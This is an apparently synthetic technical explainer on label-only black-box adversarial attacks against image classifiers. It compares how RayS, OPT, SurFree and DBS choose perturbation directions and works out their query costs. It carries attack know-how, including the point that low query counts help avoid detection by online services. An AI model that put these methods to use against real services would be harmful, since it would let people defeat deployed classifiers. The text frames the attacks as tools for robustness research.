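# Selecting among candidate search directions in query-based black-box adversarial attacks

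## What a label-only attack must decide

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. The problem is best known from image classification, where a model names what a photograph shows. People often cannot see the changes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced attacks that need only a model's final answer, describes how the image-recognition network VGG-19 can recognise a tiger cat perfectly but give a drastically different answer after small changes to the pixels.

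An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding an altered image that the model misclassifies. Many attacks pick a pattern of change, find how strongly they must apply it before the model errs, and then look for a better pattern. The attacker must repeatedly choose among several candidate patterns. Seeing inside the model gives the attacker good guidance for this choice. An attacker who sees only the model's answers must make further queries to choose, and methods differ considerably in how many they use.

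### What the attacker can see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Such an attacker can compute a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value pushes the model toward an error, and how strongly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the output, as any customer of an online service could, and each submission is called a query.

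Score-based black-box attacks use the model's confidence in its answers, while decision-based, or hard-label, attacks get only the top predicted label. This restriction is realistic. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to medical-imaging systems and commercial interfaces that withhold confidences because of privacy rules or the limits of mobile hardware.

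Without scores, an attacker usually cannot tell whether a small change to an image helped. Suppose a change lowers the model's confidence in "tiger cat" from 0.93 to 0.91. A score-based attacker knows that the change helped, but a hard-label attacker sees "tiger cat" both times and learns almost nothing. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) explains that the loss, the number an attacker tries to push up or down, becomes a step function, flat nearly everywhere with sudden jumps. The attacker therefore has no slope to follow and can learn from small changes only near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted label switches.

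*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries to produce an adversarial example, while decision-based attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives an upper range of tens of thousands. Early attacks needed even more. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cheng and colleagues used between about 71,000 and 237,000 queries, depending on how small a change they wanted. Recent work uses much smaller budgets. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks at four budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries.

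NIST names reducing the number of queries as the primary challenge for black-box attacks. Queries take time and often money, and the service can log them. A label-only attack sends many nearly identical images, a pattern that stateful defences try to detect by storing earlier queries. An attack that needs 50,000 queries may therefore be impractical against a real service, whereas one that needs 200 is a threat.

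Researchers who want to defend models also run these attacks. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) used a label-only attack to test models that had appeared robust. For some of them, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) was as much as 28% lower than under projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack. Some defences make gradients useless without moving the decision boundary away from the images, and an attack that doesn't use gradients can show that these models are still vulnerable.

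### Direction, magnitude and boundary distance

The attacker starts with an image that the model classifies correctly, a limit ε on how far the image may be perturbed, and a query budget. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen beforehand, which is much harder. Either attack succeeds only if it stays within both the limit and the budget. Choosing among candidates uses queries from the same budget. Yuan and colleagues count one query for each test of a candidate, and the later stage that improves the chosen candidate gets whatever queries remain.

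An image x is a list of N numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and a 224 by 224 image has 150,528. The attacker submits x + r·d, where the direction d is the pattern of change and the magnitude r is how far the image moves along it.

These attacks mostly measure the size of a change by its l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single entry. Yuan and colleagues use a limit of 0.03 for small images, which allows every entry to move by about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing every entry by 0.03 gives the same norm as changing one entry by 0.03, so the attacker may as well use the full allowance everywhere. This leads to sign directions, in which every entry of d is +1 or −1. The l-infinity norm of r·d is then r, as *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) states.

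For a real network, sign directions are a good place to look, but they aren't guaranteed to include the best solution. Wang and colleagues describe it as proved that the best solution is a sign direction, but the support that Chen and Gu offer is more modest. They show that if the loss is linear, the best permitted change uses the full allowance in every entry, and that in practice projected gradient descent mostly ends up at such points too. Considering only sign directions still leaves 2^N candidates, which for a 32-by-32 colour image is a number with 925 digits.

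Each direction has a boundary distance, the smallest magnitude at which it does what the attacker wants. With F for the model and y for the correct label, an untargeted attack has

g(d) = inf{ r > 0 : F(x + r·d) ≠ y }

where "inf" (infimum) stands for the lower end of the set of magnitudes that work. For a targeted attack the condition becomes F(x + r·d) = t, with t the label the attacker wants. If no magnitude works, g(d) is infinite. An attack that returns direction d succeeds if g(d) ≤ ε.

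Cheng and colleagues introduced this formulation, which makes up for much of what the attacker loses without scores. Although the label changes abruptly, a slight turn of the direction usually changes the boundary distance g only slightly, even for models such as decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps. The attacker can therefore try to minimise g, but no query returns its value directly.

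### What one query reveals

To learn about g(d), the attacker picks a magnitude r, submits x + r·d and checks from the label whether the direction worked. The query therefore yields at most one bit of information, which is naturally read as whether g(d) is at most r.

If a query at magnitude r along direction d succeeds, then g(d), the smallest magnitude at which d works, is at most r. If the query fails, the attacker can conclude that g(d) is above r only under the monotone-ray assumption, which is that once a direction works at some magnitude, it works at every larger one. Without this assumption, a ray (the straight path from x along d) could enter a region of wrong labels at 0.05, leave it at 0.08 and enter another at 0.30. A query at 0.10 would return the correct label, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that g(d) is above 0.10 when it is 0.05.

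Most methods rely on this assumption, often without stating it. Chen and Gu test a new direction once, at the smallest boundary distance found so far, and drop it if it fails, reasoning that its own boundary distance must be larger. That inference is valid only if the ray is monotone. Yuan and colleagues also discard a direction after one failed test, but they acknowledge that it may be feasible at another radius and accept the loss to save queries.

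For untargeted attacks, the assumption is somewhat plausible at the far end of the ray. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so attack programs clip them to that range. At r = 1 every entry of the image has reached 0 or 1, and only the pattern d remains, with no trace of the cat. A model will usually classify that pattern as something other than a tiger cat. This argument does not carry over to targeted attacks, because there is no particular reason for the model to classify the pattern as the target, such as "fire engine". The argument also does not rule out gaps at smaller magnitudes, which can make a comparison select the wrong direction.

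Under this assumption, the attacker can compare two directions without measuring the boundary distance along either, and Wang and colleagues build their method on this. If a perturbation of magnitude r succeeds along d₂ but fails along d₁, then g(d₂) ≤ r < g(d₁), and d₂ is the better direction. If both succeed, r is too large to separate them, and if both fail, it is too small. The attacker has to find a magnitude between the two boundary distances without knowing either.

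### Why a smaller distance means a better direction

A smaller g(d) is better by definition, since the attack succeeds when g(d) falls to ε or below. Attackers also have a geometric reason to prefer smaller boundary distances, even when none is yet near ε.

Suppose the decision boundary near the image is flat, a plane made up of the points z with w·z + b = 0. The vector w is the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, and it runs along the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. The shortest way to the boundary goes straight along the normal. Call its length R, which equals |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Along any other direction the image has to travel farther. Liu and colleagues substitute x + r·d into the equation of the plane and solve for r. For a direction of length 1 that points toward the boundary, this gives

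g(d) = R / (cosine of the angle between d and the normal)

A direction along the normal has cosine 1 and reaches the boundary at distance R. At a cosine of 0.5 the distance is 2R, and at 0.1 it is 10R. Sign directions have length √N instead of 1, so their magnitudes in the l-infinity norm are smaller by a factor of √N. This factor is the same for every sign direction, so it doesn't change the order of the candidates.

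By comparing boundary distances, the attacker thus indirectly compares angles to a gradient it cannot see. If the boundary is flat, the best sign direction matches the sign of the normal at every entry. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step white-box attack, would take this direction, and Liu and colleagues treat it as the ideal for label-only attacks to approximate.

The formula also shows why a random direction is a poor choice. In a space with many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any given normal, so its cosine is close to zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary curves little enough, the Euclidean distance to it along a random direction is typically about √N times the shortest distance. This factor is about 55 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 388 for a 224-by-224 one. They also showed that the factor falls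 to √(N/m) if the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. If m is one hundredth of N, the factor is about ten.

Real boundaries are not flat everywhere. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices through the boundary around a single image that range from mostly flat to highly curved, depending on the directions that span the slice. The formula therefore predicts individual distances poorly. Because of curvature, the candidate with the smallest g(d) may also not be the closest in angle to the normal, and so may not be the best one to keep improving. A candidate with g(d) ≤ ε has still succeeded, whatever the shape of the boundary.

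### Four directions

An attacker can obtain candidate directions by generating different starting patterns, flipping the signs in different blocks of the current best direction, or drawing directions at random. In a targeted attack, the differences between the original image and images of the target class are also candidates.

Take an untargeted attack with four sign directions whose rays are monotone:

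| Direction | Boundary distance g(d) |
|---|---|
| A | 0.07 |
| B | 0.09 |
| C | 0.11 |
| D | 0.36 |

The numbers are invented for illustration, but their size is realistic. In tests on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Liu and colleagues measured average starting distances of 0.078 for their best kind of starting pattern and 0.363 for Gaussian noise.

The attacker does not know the values in the right-hand column. A query at magnitude 0.50 succeeds for all four directions and one at 0.05 fails for all four, so neither helps the attacker choose. At 0.20 only D fails, which rules out the worst candidate but does not rank the other three. To single out A with one magnitude, the attacker has to test between 0.07 and 0.09, which is a fiftieth of the range from 0 to 1.

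The possible mistakes also differ greatly in size. Choosing B instead of A increases the perturbation magnitude by 0.02, which later improvement of the direction may well recover. Choosing D instead of A increases it by 0.29, and if the boundary is flat, D's cosine with the normal is only about a fifth of A's. An attacker short of queries might reasonably use some to rule out D and then guess among the rest. But if the perturbation limit is 0.08, A is already a successful attack and B is not, so the guess matters a great deal.

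## Measuring candidates one at a time

The most direct way to choose is to measure the boundary distance of every candidate and keep the candidate with the smallest. A boundary search measures this distance by bisection. The attacker starts with an interval whose lower end does not change the label and whose upper end does, queries the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the label changes. An interval from 0 to 1 has a width of 1/2ⁿ after n queries, so a precision of τ takes log₂(1/τ) queries, rounded up. For example, a precision of 0.001 takes ten queries, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

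For example, direction A has a boundary distance of 0.07. Queries at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 succeed, one at 0.0625 fails, and six more narrow the interval to between 0.0693 and 0.0703. The attacker keeps the upper end because a query at that magnitude succeeded.

Measuring K candidates this way takes about K·log₂(1/τ) queries, which is 40 for the four directions in the example and 1,000 for a hundred. Halving the error takes only one more query per candidate, but each extra candidate takes another ten. The count also assumes that each direction works at magnitude 1, and checking this adds one query per candidate.

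Many of these queries don't affect which candidate is chosen. After two queries along D, the attacker knows that its boundary distance lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A has already succeeded at 0.25, so D cannot be the best candidate, yet the exhaustive method uses eight more queries to find D's distance to three decimal places. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* describes binary search for the distance along a ray as having "a high query cost", and most of the methods below are attempts to avoid spending that many queries on losing candidates.

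### Searching near a known distance

Cheng and colleagues' OPT attack uses two boundary searches. The first is for a direction the attacker knows nothing about. It tests magnitudes in equal steps outward from the image until the label changes, then bisects the last step.

This coarse scan can take more queries than bisecting from 0 to 1, but when a ray is not monotone it can find a nearer boundary that bisection misses. The earlier example of such a ray has wrong labels from 0.05 to 0.08 and again from 0.30 onward. Bisection from 0 to 1 finds a wrong label at 0.5 but not at 0.25, and converges to 0.30. A scan in steps of 0.02 finds a wrong label at 0.06, on its third query, and five halvings then place the boundary at 0.05 to within 0.001. For direction D, the same scan would take 18 steps before the bisection began. It would also miss any region of wrong labels that fits between two steps.

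OPT's second search is for a direction that differs only slightly from one the attacker has already measured. It starts from the old distance v:

1. Query the new direction at v.
2. If the query fails, multiply the magnitude by 1.01 repeatedly until one succeeds. If it succeeds, multiply by 0.99 repeatedly until one fails.
3. Bisect between the last two magnitudes until the interval is within the tolerance, and return the upper end.

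Suppose v is 0.07 and the new direction's boundary distance is 0.0712. Queries at 0.07 and 0.0707 fail and one at 0.0714 succeeds, so three queries narrow the boundary to an interval 0.0007 wide, which meets a tolerance of 0.001. Bisection starting from 0 and 1 would have taken ten queries. At a tolerance of 0.00001, the local search needs ten queries and a fresh bisection needs 17.

However, the 1% steps are a poor way to compare unrelated candidates. Starting from A's distance of 0.07, the attacker would need 27 queries just to bracket B at 0.09, and 166 to bracket D at 0.36. OPT can use such small steps because it mostly measures slight variations on one direction to estimate how the boundary distance changes. An attacker choosing among different starting patterns cannot assume that the distances are close.

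### Ten queries or twenty

Published figures for the number of queries per search differ by a factor of two. Wang and colleagues count about 10 for each search in RayS, the attack by Chen and Gu, at an accuracy of 0.001. Liu and colleagues, citing RayS, give about 20 per direction at the same accuracy. In the same appendix, though, they report that their own procedure for choosing between two directions cuts the average number of queries per comparison from 20 to about 13.

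Comparing two directions by measuring both takes two searches. If a search takes 10 queries, a comparison takes 20, and the second figure from Liu and colleagues agrees with the count by Wang and colleagues. The figure of 20 queries per direction may therefore be the total for a comparison, reported as if it were for a single search.

It may also come from a difference in units. In Chen and Gu's released code, the tolerance of 0.001 applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, not to the change in each entry. A sign direction for a 224-by-224 colour image has a length of about 388, so the first search covers an interval from 0 to 388. Narrowing that to 0.001 takes 19 halvings, and the check before the search brings the total to 20. That tolerance is equivalent to a change of about 0.0000026 per entry, nearly 400 times finer than 0.001.

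Either explanation would account for the number, but Liu and colleagues do not show how they arrived at it. A search over magnitudes from 0 to 1 with a precision of 0.001 takes ten queries.

### Testing before searching

An attacker who has measured one direction can avoid most searches with the one-query test from RayS. The attacker queries each new candidate once at r_best, the smallest boundary distance found so far, and drops the candidate if the query fails. If the query succeeds, the attacker searches between 0 and r_best and records the new distance.

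It now takes one query instead of ten to reject a losing candidate. A winning candidate needs at most eleven, and usually fewer, because its search starts from a shorter interval. When r_best is 0.07, seven halvings are enough for a precision of 0.001.

Chen and Gu call this test a fast check and make it the central part of RayS. They note that an earlier attack contained a similar check but used the result to estimate a gradient, whereas RayS drops the candidates that fail.

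### How RayS generates its candidates

RayS makes each candidate direction as it goes, by changing the best one found so far, so the result of one test affects which direction it tests next.

In the simple version, the attack flips the sign of one entry of the direction, tests the result, keeps the flip if the boundary distance falls, and moves to the next entry. Chen and Gu prove that with enough queries this ends at a local optimum, a direction that no single flip can improve. But one pass through a 224-by-224 colour image needs at least 150,528 queries, and each flip barely changes the boundary distance.

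The version they use in all their experiments flips large blocks first. At stage s, it divides the direction into 2ˢ equal blocks and tries flipping each one in turn. Stage 0 flips the whole direction, stage 1 each half, stage 2 each quarter, and so on, until the blocks are single entries or the queries run out. Since the direction starts as all +1, the first candidate is all −1, which darkens every pixel equally. The best distance starts at infinity, so this candidate passes the check if a completely black image changes the label.

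The method works because neighbouring entries of the gradient are correlated. If darkening one pixel helps, darkening the pixel beside it probably helps too, and one query can test hundreds of such changes together.

As an example, suppose an image x has four entries and the boundary is flat, with normal w = (−4, −3, 2, −1), and the image starts at w·x + b = −0.6. If w·d is positive, moving the image along a direction d reaches the boundary at a magnitude of 0.6/(w·d).

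| Block flipped | Direction tested | Boundary distance | Best distance before the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | − − − − | 0.100 | none | search and keep |
| First half | + + − − | none | 0.100 | drop |
| Second half | − − + + | 0.075 | 0.100 | search and keep |
| Entry 1 | + − + + | none | 0.075 | drop |
| Entry 2 | − + + + | 0.300 | 0.075 | drop |
| Entry 3 | − − − + | 0.150 | 0.075 | drop |
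| Entry 4 | − − + − | 0.060 | 0.075 | search and keep |

RayS finds the best of the 16 possible sign directions after testing seven. At a precision of 0.001, the seven checks and three searches take 31 queries, while running a full search on each of the seven candidates would take 70.

The flip of the second half also shows a weakness. Entry 3 had the wrong sign and entry 4 the right one, so flipping both corrected entry 3 but made entry 4 wrong. The distance fell to 0.075, whereas flipping entry 3 alone would have reduced it to 0.060. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation. They attribute it to RayS dividing the image into equal parts regardless of where the gradient's sign changes. Their own attack instead groups consecutive entries that share a sign in its starting direction.

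The pseudocode in the RayS paper swaps the two branches of the bisection, so it lowers the upper end after a failure. The released code has them right.

### How well RayS performed

Chen and Gu gave each attack up to 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 correctly classified images. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images and OPT on 14.2%. Sign-OPT, a later version of OPT, succeeded on 36.0%. HSJA, which uses many queries to estimate the boundary's normal direction, succeeded on 19.9%. Successful RayS attacks took a mean of 574 queries and a median of 296.

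These numbers also imply that the successful directions were coarse. Every candidate requires at least one query, and stages 0 to 7 contain 255 candidates. Half of the successful attacks therefore ended before RayS finished stage 8, where each block still contains 588 entries. In the released code, such a block is a strip less than three rows high in one colour channel.

The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images. With a limit of 0.031, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images and HSJA on 99.7%, although RayS used fewer queries on average (793 against 1,022).

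It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the one-query test. RayS also restricts itself to sign directions and flips large blocks, and according to the RayS paper, the other attacks were designed for Euclidean distance and then extended to the l-infinity norm. The large gap on ImageNet could come mostly from that mismatch. The query averages are also hard to compare because they include only successful attacks. HSJA's median on ResNet-50 was 183 queries, lower than RayS's, but it succeeded on only a fifth of the images, presumably the easiest.

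The test saves queries on each losing candidate because of how the procedure works, regardless of these results. RayS still runs a search whenever a candidate wins, and Wang and colleagues later reduced the total number of queries by avoiding that search too.

### SurFree's trials

According to Wang and colleagues, the attack in *SurFree (2020)* tests various directions to avoid estimating a gradient. To that extent it resembles RayS, where a candidate must also pass a test before the attacker uses more queries on it.

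*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, explains that SurFree starts from a point on the boundary, treats the boundary around it as a flat plane, and uses the plane's properties to guide its search. RayS doesn't assume a flat boundary, and its check at r_best is sound on a curved one as long as each ray is monotone. Both attacks try a direction before using more queries on it, but the query counts worked out next are for the RayS rule. *Back in Black* reports that SurFree did better than leading attacks under small query limits, such as one thousand, and remained competitive without a limit.

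### What the test costs in random order

The saving from testing first depends on how often a new candidate beats all the earlier ones. Suppose the attacker has a fixed list of K candidates, shuffles it, and no two boundary distances are equal. Among the first j candidates, each is equally likely to be the best, so the j-th is a new best with probability 1/j. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of full searches:

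H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

This sum, the K-th harmonic number, grows very slowly. It is about 2.1 for four candidates, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand. The first candidate always needs a search, and each of the other K − 1 needs a test, so with ten queries per search the expected total is

(K − 1) + 10·H_K

| Candidates | Searching all | Testing before searching, on average |
|---|---|---|
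| 4 | 40 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 38 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,074 |

With a thousand candidates, the searches use only about 75 of the queries and nearly all the rest are single tests, so faster searches would hardly help. To use much less than one query per candidate, the attacker would have to drop some candidates without testing them.

For a hundred candidates, the total has a standard deviation of about 19 queries, so 130 or 170 would be unremarkable. The order matters more for a short list. If A comes first in the example, the attacker uses ten queries to measure it and one to reject each of the others, 13 in all. If the candidates come in the order D, C, B, A, each is a new best, and the four searches and three tests take 43 queries, slightly more than searching all four without testing.

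Those totals assume ten queries for every search. RayS starts each later search from r_best instead of 1, which reduces the total to 36 queries in the worst order and about 21 on average over all orders. Even in the worst order, testing first uses fewer queries than four full searches. Finding a good candidate early saves queries, so an attacker with any reason to expect one candidate to be good should measure that one first.

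RayS will search more often than H_K suggests, because its candidates are variations on the current best rather than a shuffled list, and many of them are improvements. If the boundary is flat, flipping a block helps exactly when its entries' combined effect is to move the image away from the boundary. Once RayS has dealt with a block, the block as a whole moves the image toward the boundary, so at most one of its halves can still move it away. If the contributions of the two halves were independent and normally distributed, each half would do so a quarter of the time. RayS would then search for one candidate in four, at an average of at most 3.5 queries per candidate. The share should be lower for real images, where neighbouring pixels tend to move the image in the same direction relative to the boundary.

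### When an exact distance is worth its price

One query at the perturbation limit is enough to determine whether an attack has succeeded, without measuring the exact distance. Wang and colleagues add that early in an attack, most directions are far from the best and have boundary distances above the limit, so measuring them to three decimal places is wasted effort.

Estimating a slope, however, magnifies errors in the measured distances. OPT compares the boundary distances of two directions that differ by a random change scaled by 0.005, then divides the difference by 0.005, which multiplies any error by 200. If each distance is up to 0.001 too high, the estimated slope can be off by 0.2. The convergence proof by Cheng and colleagues therefore requires the error in each distance to shrink along with the scale of the change. Bisection makes this practical because each further halving takes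 only one query, but the attacker needs these extra queries for every distance in the estimate.

Exact distances are also useful for measuring a model's robustness. Chen and Gu propose averaging the boundary distance over all test images. Unlike robust accuracy, this average doesn't depend on a chosen limit, and the two measures can rank models differently. In the ranking published with Chen and Gu's code, a model by Wu and colleagues has the largest average distance, 0.0480 against 0.0465 for one by Carmon and colleagues. At a limit of 0.031, however, the Carmon model classified more images correctly under attack, 64.6% against 63.2%.

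Such an average is accurate only if the attack finds good directions. On one adversarially trained model, Chen and Gu obtained average distances of 0.038 with RayS, 0.060 with HSJA and 0.202 with Sign-OPT. The true average distance to the nearest boundary is therefore at most 0.038. An error of 0.001 in a boundary search hardly matters compared with the differences between these attacks.

Measuring a candidate's distance precisely helps most when many candidates remain to be tested. Suppose the attacker measures A first but stops after three queries, knowing only that it works at 0.125. B and C also work at 0.125, so both pass the test and need more queries. Seven more queries on A would lower r_best to 0.0703, and B and C would then each fail after one query. With a hundred candidates left, those seven queries could save hundreds of later ones.

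If the last candidate succeeds at r_best, it is the best of the candidates, and the attacker can choose it without running the search. An attacker who needs only the direction can stop there, which reduces the total for the order D, C, B, A from 43 queries to 33. An attacker who plans to keep improving the direction still has to run the search, because the distance it finds becomes the next r_best.

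## Testing all candidates at one magnitude and discarding the failures

Chen and Gu's one-query test checks the candidates one at a time, so the number of queries it needs depends on their order. An attacker who has every candidate from the start can instead query all of them at one magnitude and, if any succeed, discard the ones that fail.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the starting direction of their attack, DPAttack, this way in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*. They call the selection step Dynamic Blocksize Selection (DBS) because its candidates differ in the size of the blocks into which the attacker cuts the image.

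### Starting directions from the image's own frequencies

The attacker builds each candidate from the image alone, without any queries. The construction uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also the basis of JPEG compression. It rewrites a block of w by w pixels as a sum of w² wave patterns, from a uniform shade to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient, the amount of that pattern in the block. For a given block size w, the attacker takes these steps:

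1. Convert the image from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each channel into blocks of w by w.
2. Transform every block.
3. For each frequency, calculate the standard deviation of its coefficient across the blocks.
4. Add Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to the coefficient in every block.
5. Transform back, subtract the original image and keep only the sign of each entry, using +1 for any zero.

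With w = 8, a 224-by-224 image has 784 blocks and 64 frequencies in each channel. In photographs, coarse patterns vary more from block to block than fine ones, so most of the noise goes into coarse patterns. The resulting sign direction consists of patches in which neighbouring pixels mostly have the same sign.

Liu and colleagues settled on this noise after measuring which frequencies affect models most. They added noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the model's loss. The loss was highest for low frequencies and fell unevenly toward high ones. The natural variation in unaltered photographs falls in a similar way, so they use it as a substitute for measurements on the target model, which a label-only attacker cannot make. How well the two curves correlate depends on the model and the channel:

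| Channel | ViT-B-32 | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Blue colour difference | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Red colour difference | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

Liu and colleagues describe the correlation as strong for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B-32, a vision transformer. For ResNet-50, it is strong only in the colour channels, and they report that all three models are much less sensitive to colour than to brightness. The photograph's statistics are therefore almost no help in predicting which frequencies ResNet-50 is sensitive to in the brightness channel.

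The frequency-based directions start close to ResNet-50's boundary, at an average magnitude of 0.078. Two simpler patterns do nearly as well. Directions made from randomly placed coloured squares average 0.091. Alternating strips of +1 and −1 average 0.108, but their median is 0.072, close to the frequency-based directions' 0.069. RayS starts from the all +1 direction, which averages 0.518. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having patches of opposite sign, and only a little from the exact frequencies.

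The average of 0.363 for Gaussian noise exaggerates the improvement. Gaussian noise is not a sign direction, so it changes most entries by much less than its l-infinity norm. The average Euclidean lengths are 49.4 for Gaussian noise and 28.9 for the frequency-based directions, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 4.7.

The paper also offers a proof that these directions agree with the sign of the gradient more often than chance, but the proof requires the noise to correlate positively with a stand-in for the gradient. Noise that the attacker draws without querying the model cannot meet this condition, because every noise pattern is as likely as its negative. Averaged over draws, this noise matches the sign of any fixed gradient on half of the entries, as ordinary random noise does.

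Matching the frequencies can still help if the gradient is also concentrated in coarse patterns, because the draws then vary more in how well they agree with it. A typical draw is farther from perpendicular to the gradient, on one side or the other. Some draws will be much better than others, which gives the attacker a reason to test several.

### What the block size changes

Liu and colleagues tested block sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on ImageNet. The success rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of queries varied, and the best size depended on the model. It was 4 for ViT-B-32, 16 for the adversarially trained WideResNet-50, and 2 for ResNet-18, a smaller network that they attacked on CIFAR-10. An attacker who doesn't know which model the service uses can't tell in advance which size is best, so DBS makes one direction for each size and tests them on the image being attacked.

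Each candidate is a single random draw, so which one wins depends partly on block size and partly on luck. This makes no difference when choosing a starting direction, because the attacker uses the exact direction that won. It matters more for a shortcut. For small budgets, Liu and colleagues suggest running DBS on a few images and then using the block size that wins most often for all the others. This saves the selection queries on every later image, but it carries over only the block size, not the random draws that won.

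The block size also affects how DPAttack later refines the direction, because the smallest units DPAttack uses when flipping signs are runs of equal sign. On ImageNet, block sizes of 4, 8 and 16 produce directions with about 20,000, 11,000 and 6,000 runs, so larger blocks leave fewer but coarser units to search. DBS chooses only by the starting distance and does not account for this effect.

### The procedure

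The attacker keeps a list of surviving candidates and one interval of magnitudes, with a lower end l that starts at 0 and an upper end h that starts at 1. Each round has four steps:

1. Set r to the midpoint of l and h.
2. Query every surviving candidate at r.
3. If none succeeds, raise l to r and keep all the candidates.
4. If at least one succeeds, lower h to r and drop every candidate that failed.

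If several candidates remain when the procedure reaches its cap on rounds or queries, the attacker picks one at random. The procedure returns the chosen direction and h.

A failed query is a reason to discard a candidate only if another candidate succeeded at the same magnitude r. If all of them fail, r was too small. DBS keeps one interval for all the candidates instead of running a separate boundary search for each, and it discards any candidate whose distance to the boundary lies above that interval.

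In the example, A, B, C and D have boundary distances of 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.36:

| Round | Magnitude | Tested | Succeed | Interval afterwards | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 0 to 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C | 0 to 0.25 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.125 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0 to 0.125 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | A, B, C | none | 0.0625 to 0.125 | 14 |
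| 5 | 0.09375 | A, B, C | A, B | 0.0625 to 0.09375 | 17 |
| 6 | 0.078125 | A, B | A | 0.0625 to 0.078125 | 19 |

Isolating A takes 19 queries. Four more halvings on A alone narrow the interval to between 0.0693 and 0.0703, the same result as a full boundary search. The total is 23 queries, compared with 40 for four separate searches.

Rounds 1, 3 and 4 used ten of the 19 queries and eliminated no candidates. They did move the interval toward the region where the distances of A, B and C differ, but in each round one query on A would have given the attacker the same information as the three or four queries made.

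### Why the best candidate survives

The attacker never drops A, the candidate with the smallest boundary distance, if the model always gives the same label for the same image, A's ray is monotone, and no other candidate ties exactly with A. The attacker drops candidates only in a round where at least one of them succeeds at r. If another candidate succeeds at r, its boundary distance is at most r. A's distance is smaller, so by monotonicity A also succeeds at r and stays on the list.

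The interval is correct for the same reason. If every candidate fails at r, then A failed too, so A's distance is above r and the attacker can raise l. If any candidate succeeds, A's distance is at most r and the attacker can lower h. As long as A works at magnitude 1, the attacker knows A's distance to within 1/2ᵏ after k rounds, even without knowing yet which survivor is A.

The argument uses the monotone-ray assumption only for the best candidate, A. Suppose another candidate, D, has a gap in its ray and fails at a magnitude above its boundary distance. The attacker may drop D too early, but D would not have been selected anyway. If every candidate fails, A's failure is enough to justify raising l. A gap is harmful when it lies on A's ray and r falls inside it while another candidate succeeds. DBS then drops A because of one misleading result and never tests it again.

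Even when DBS chooses the wrong direction, the direction and magnitude it returns fool the model. The attacker changes h only when it also drops every direction that failed at the new value, so every remaining direction has succeeded at the current h. The exception is when every test fails in every round. In that case h stays at 1, a magnitude DBS never queries, and DBS returns a direction that has not succeeded at any magnitude it tested.

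### When to stop

The loop that Liu and colleagues published has no rule for stopping when one candidate remains. In the example, it would continue after round 6 with only A, using one query per round until it reached a cap. Because A has already been selected, these extra queries amount to an ordinary boundary search on A.

Whether the extra queries are wasted depends on whether the next step uses the magnitude. DPAttack's next step uses it to compare the winner with one more kind of starting direction, so a tighter value of h has some use there. An attacker who wants only the direction should stop as soon as one candidate remains, which in the example saves four queries compared with measuring A to a precision of 0.001.

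The loop also doesn't compare h with the perturbation limit. If the limit is 0.08, the attack on the example image is already complete after round 6, since A succeeded at 0.078125. The full DPAttack makes this comparison only after both selection steps. Checking after every round takes no extra queries, because the attacker already knows whether any candidate succeeded at h.

### The expected cost

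Liu and colleagues do not derive an expected number of queries for DBS, but it is easy to calculate if we assume that the candidates' distances are independent draws from one distribution and that each test magnitude is the median of that distribution within the current interval. Each surviving candidate then has an even chance of succeeding, independently of the others.

Let T(m) be the expected number of queries needed to isolate the best of m candidates, with T(1) = 0. A round takes m queries. With probability 1/2ᵐ nobody succeeds and all m remain. Otherwise some number j of them succeed and j remain. There are C(m, j) ways to choose which j succeed, each with probability 1/2ᵐ, so

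T(m) = m + (1/2ᵐ) · [ T(m) + Σ C(m, j) · T(j) ], with j running from 1 to m

For two candidates, this gives T(2) = 2 + ¼·[T(2) + 2·0 + T(2)], so T(2) = 4. For three, the same steps give 6. The general solution is

T(m) = 2m for every m of at least 2

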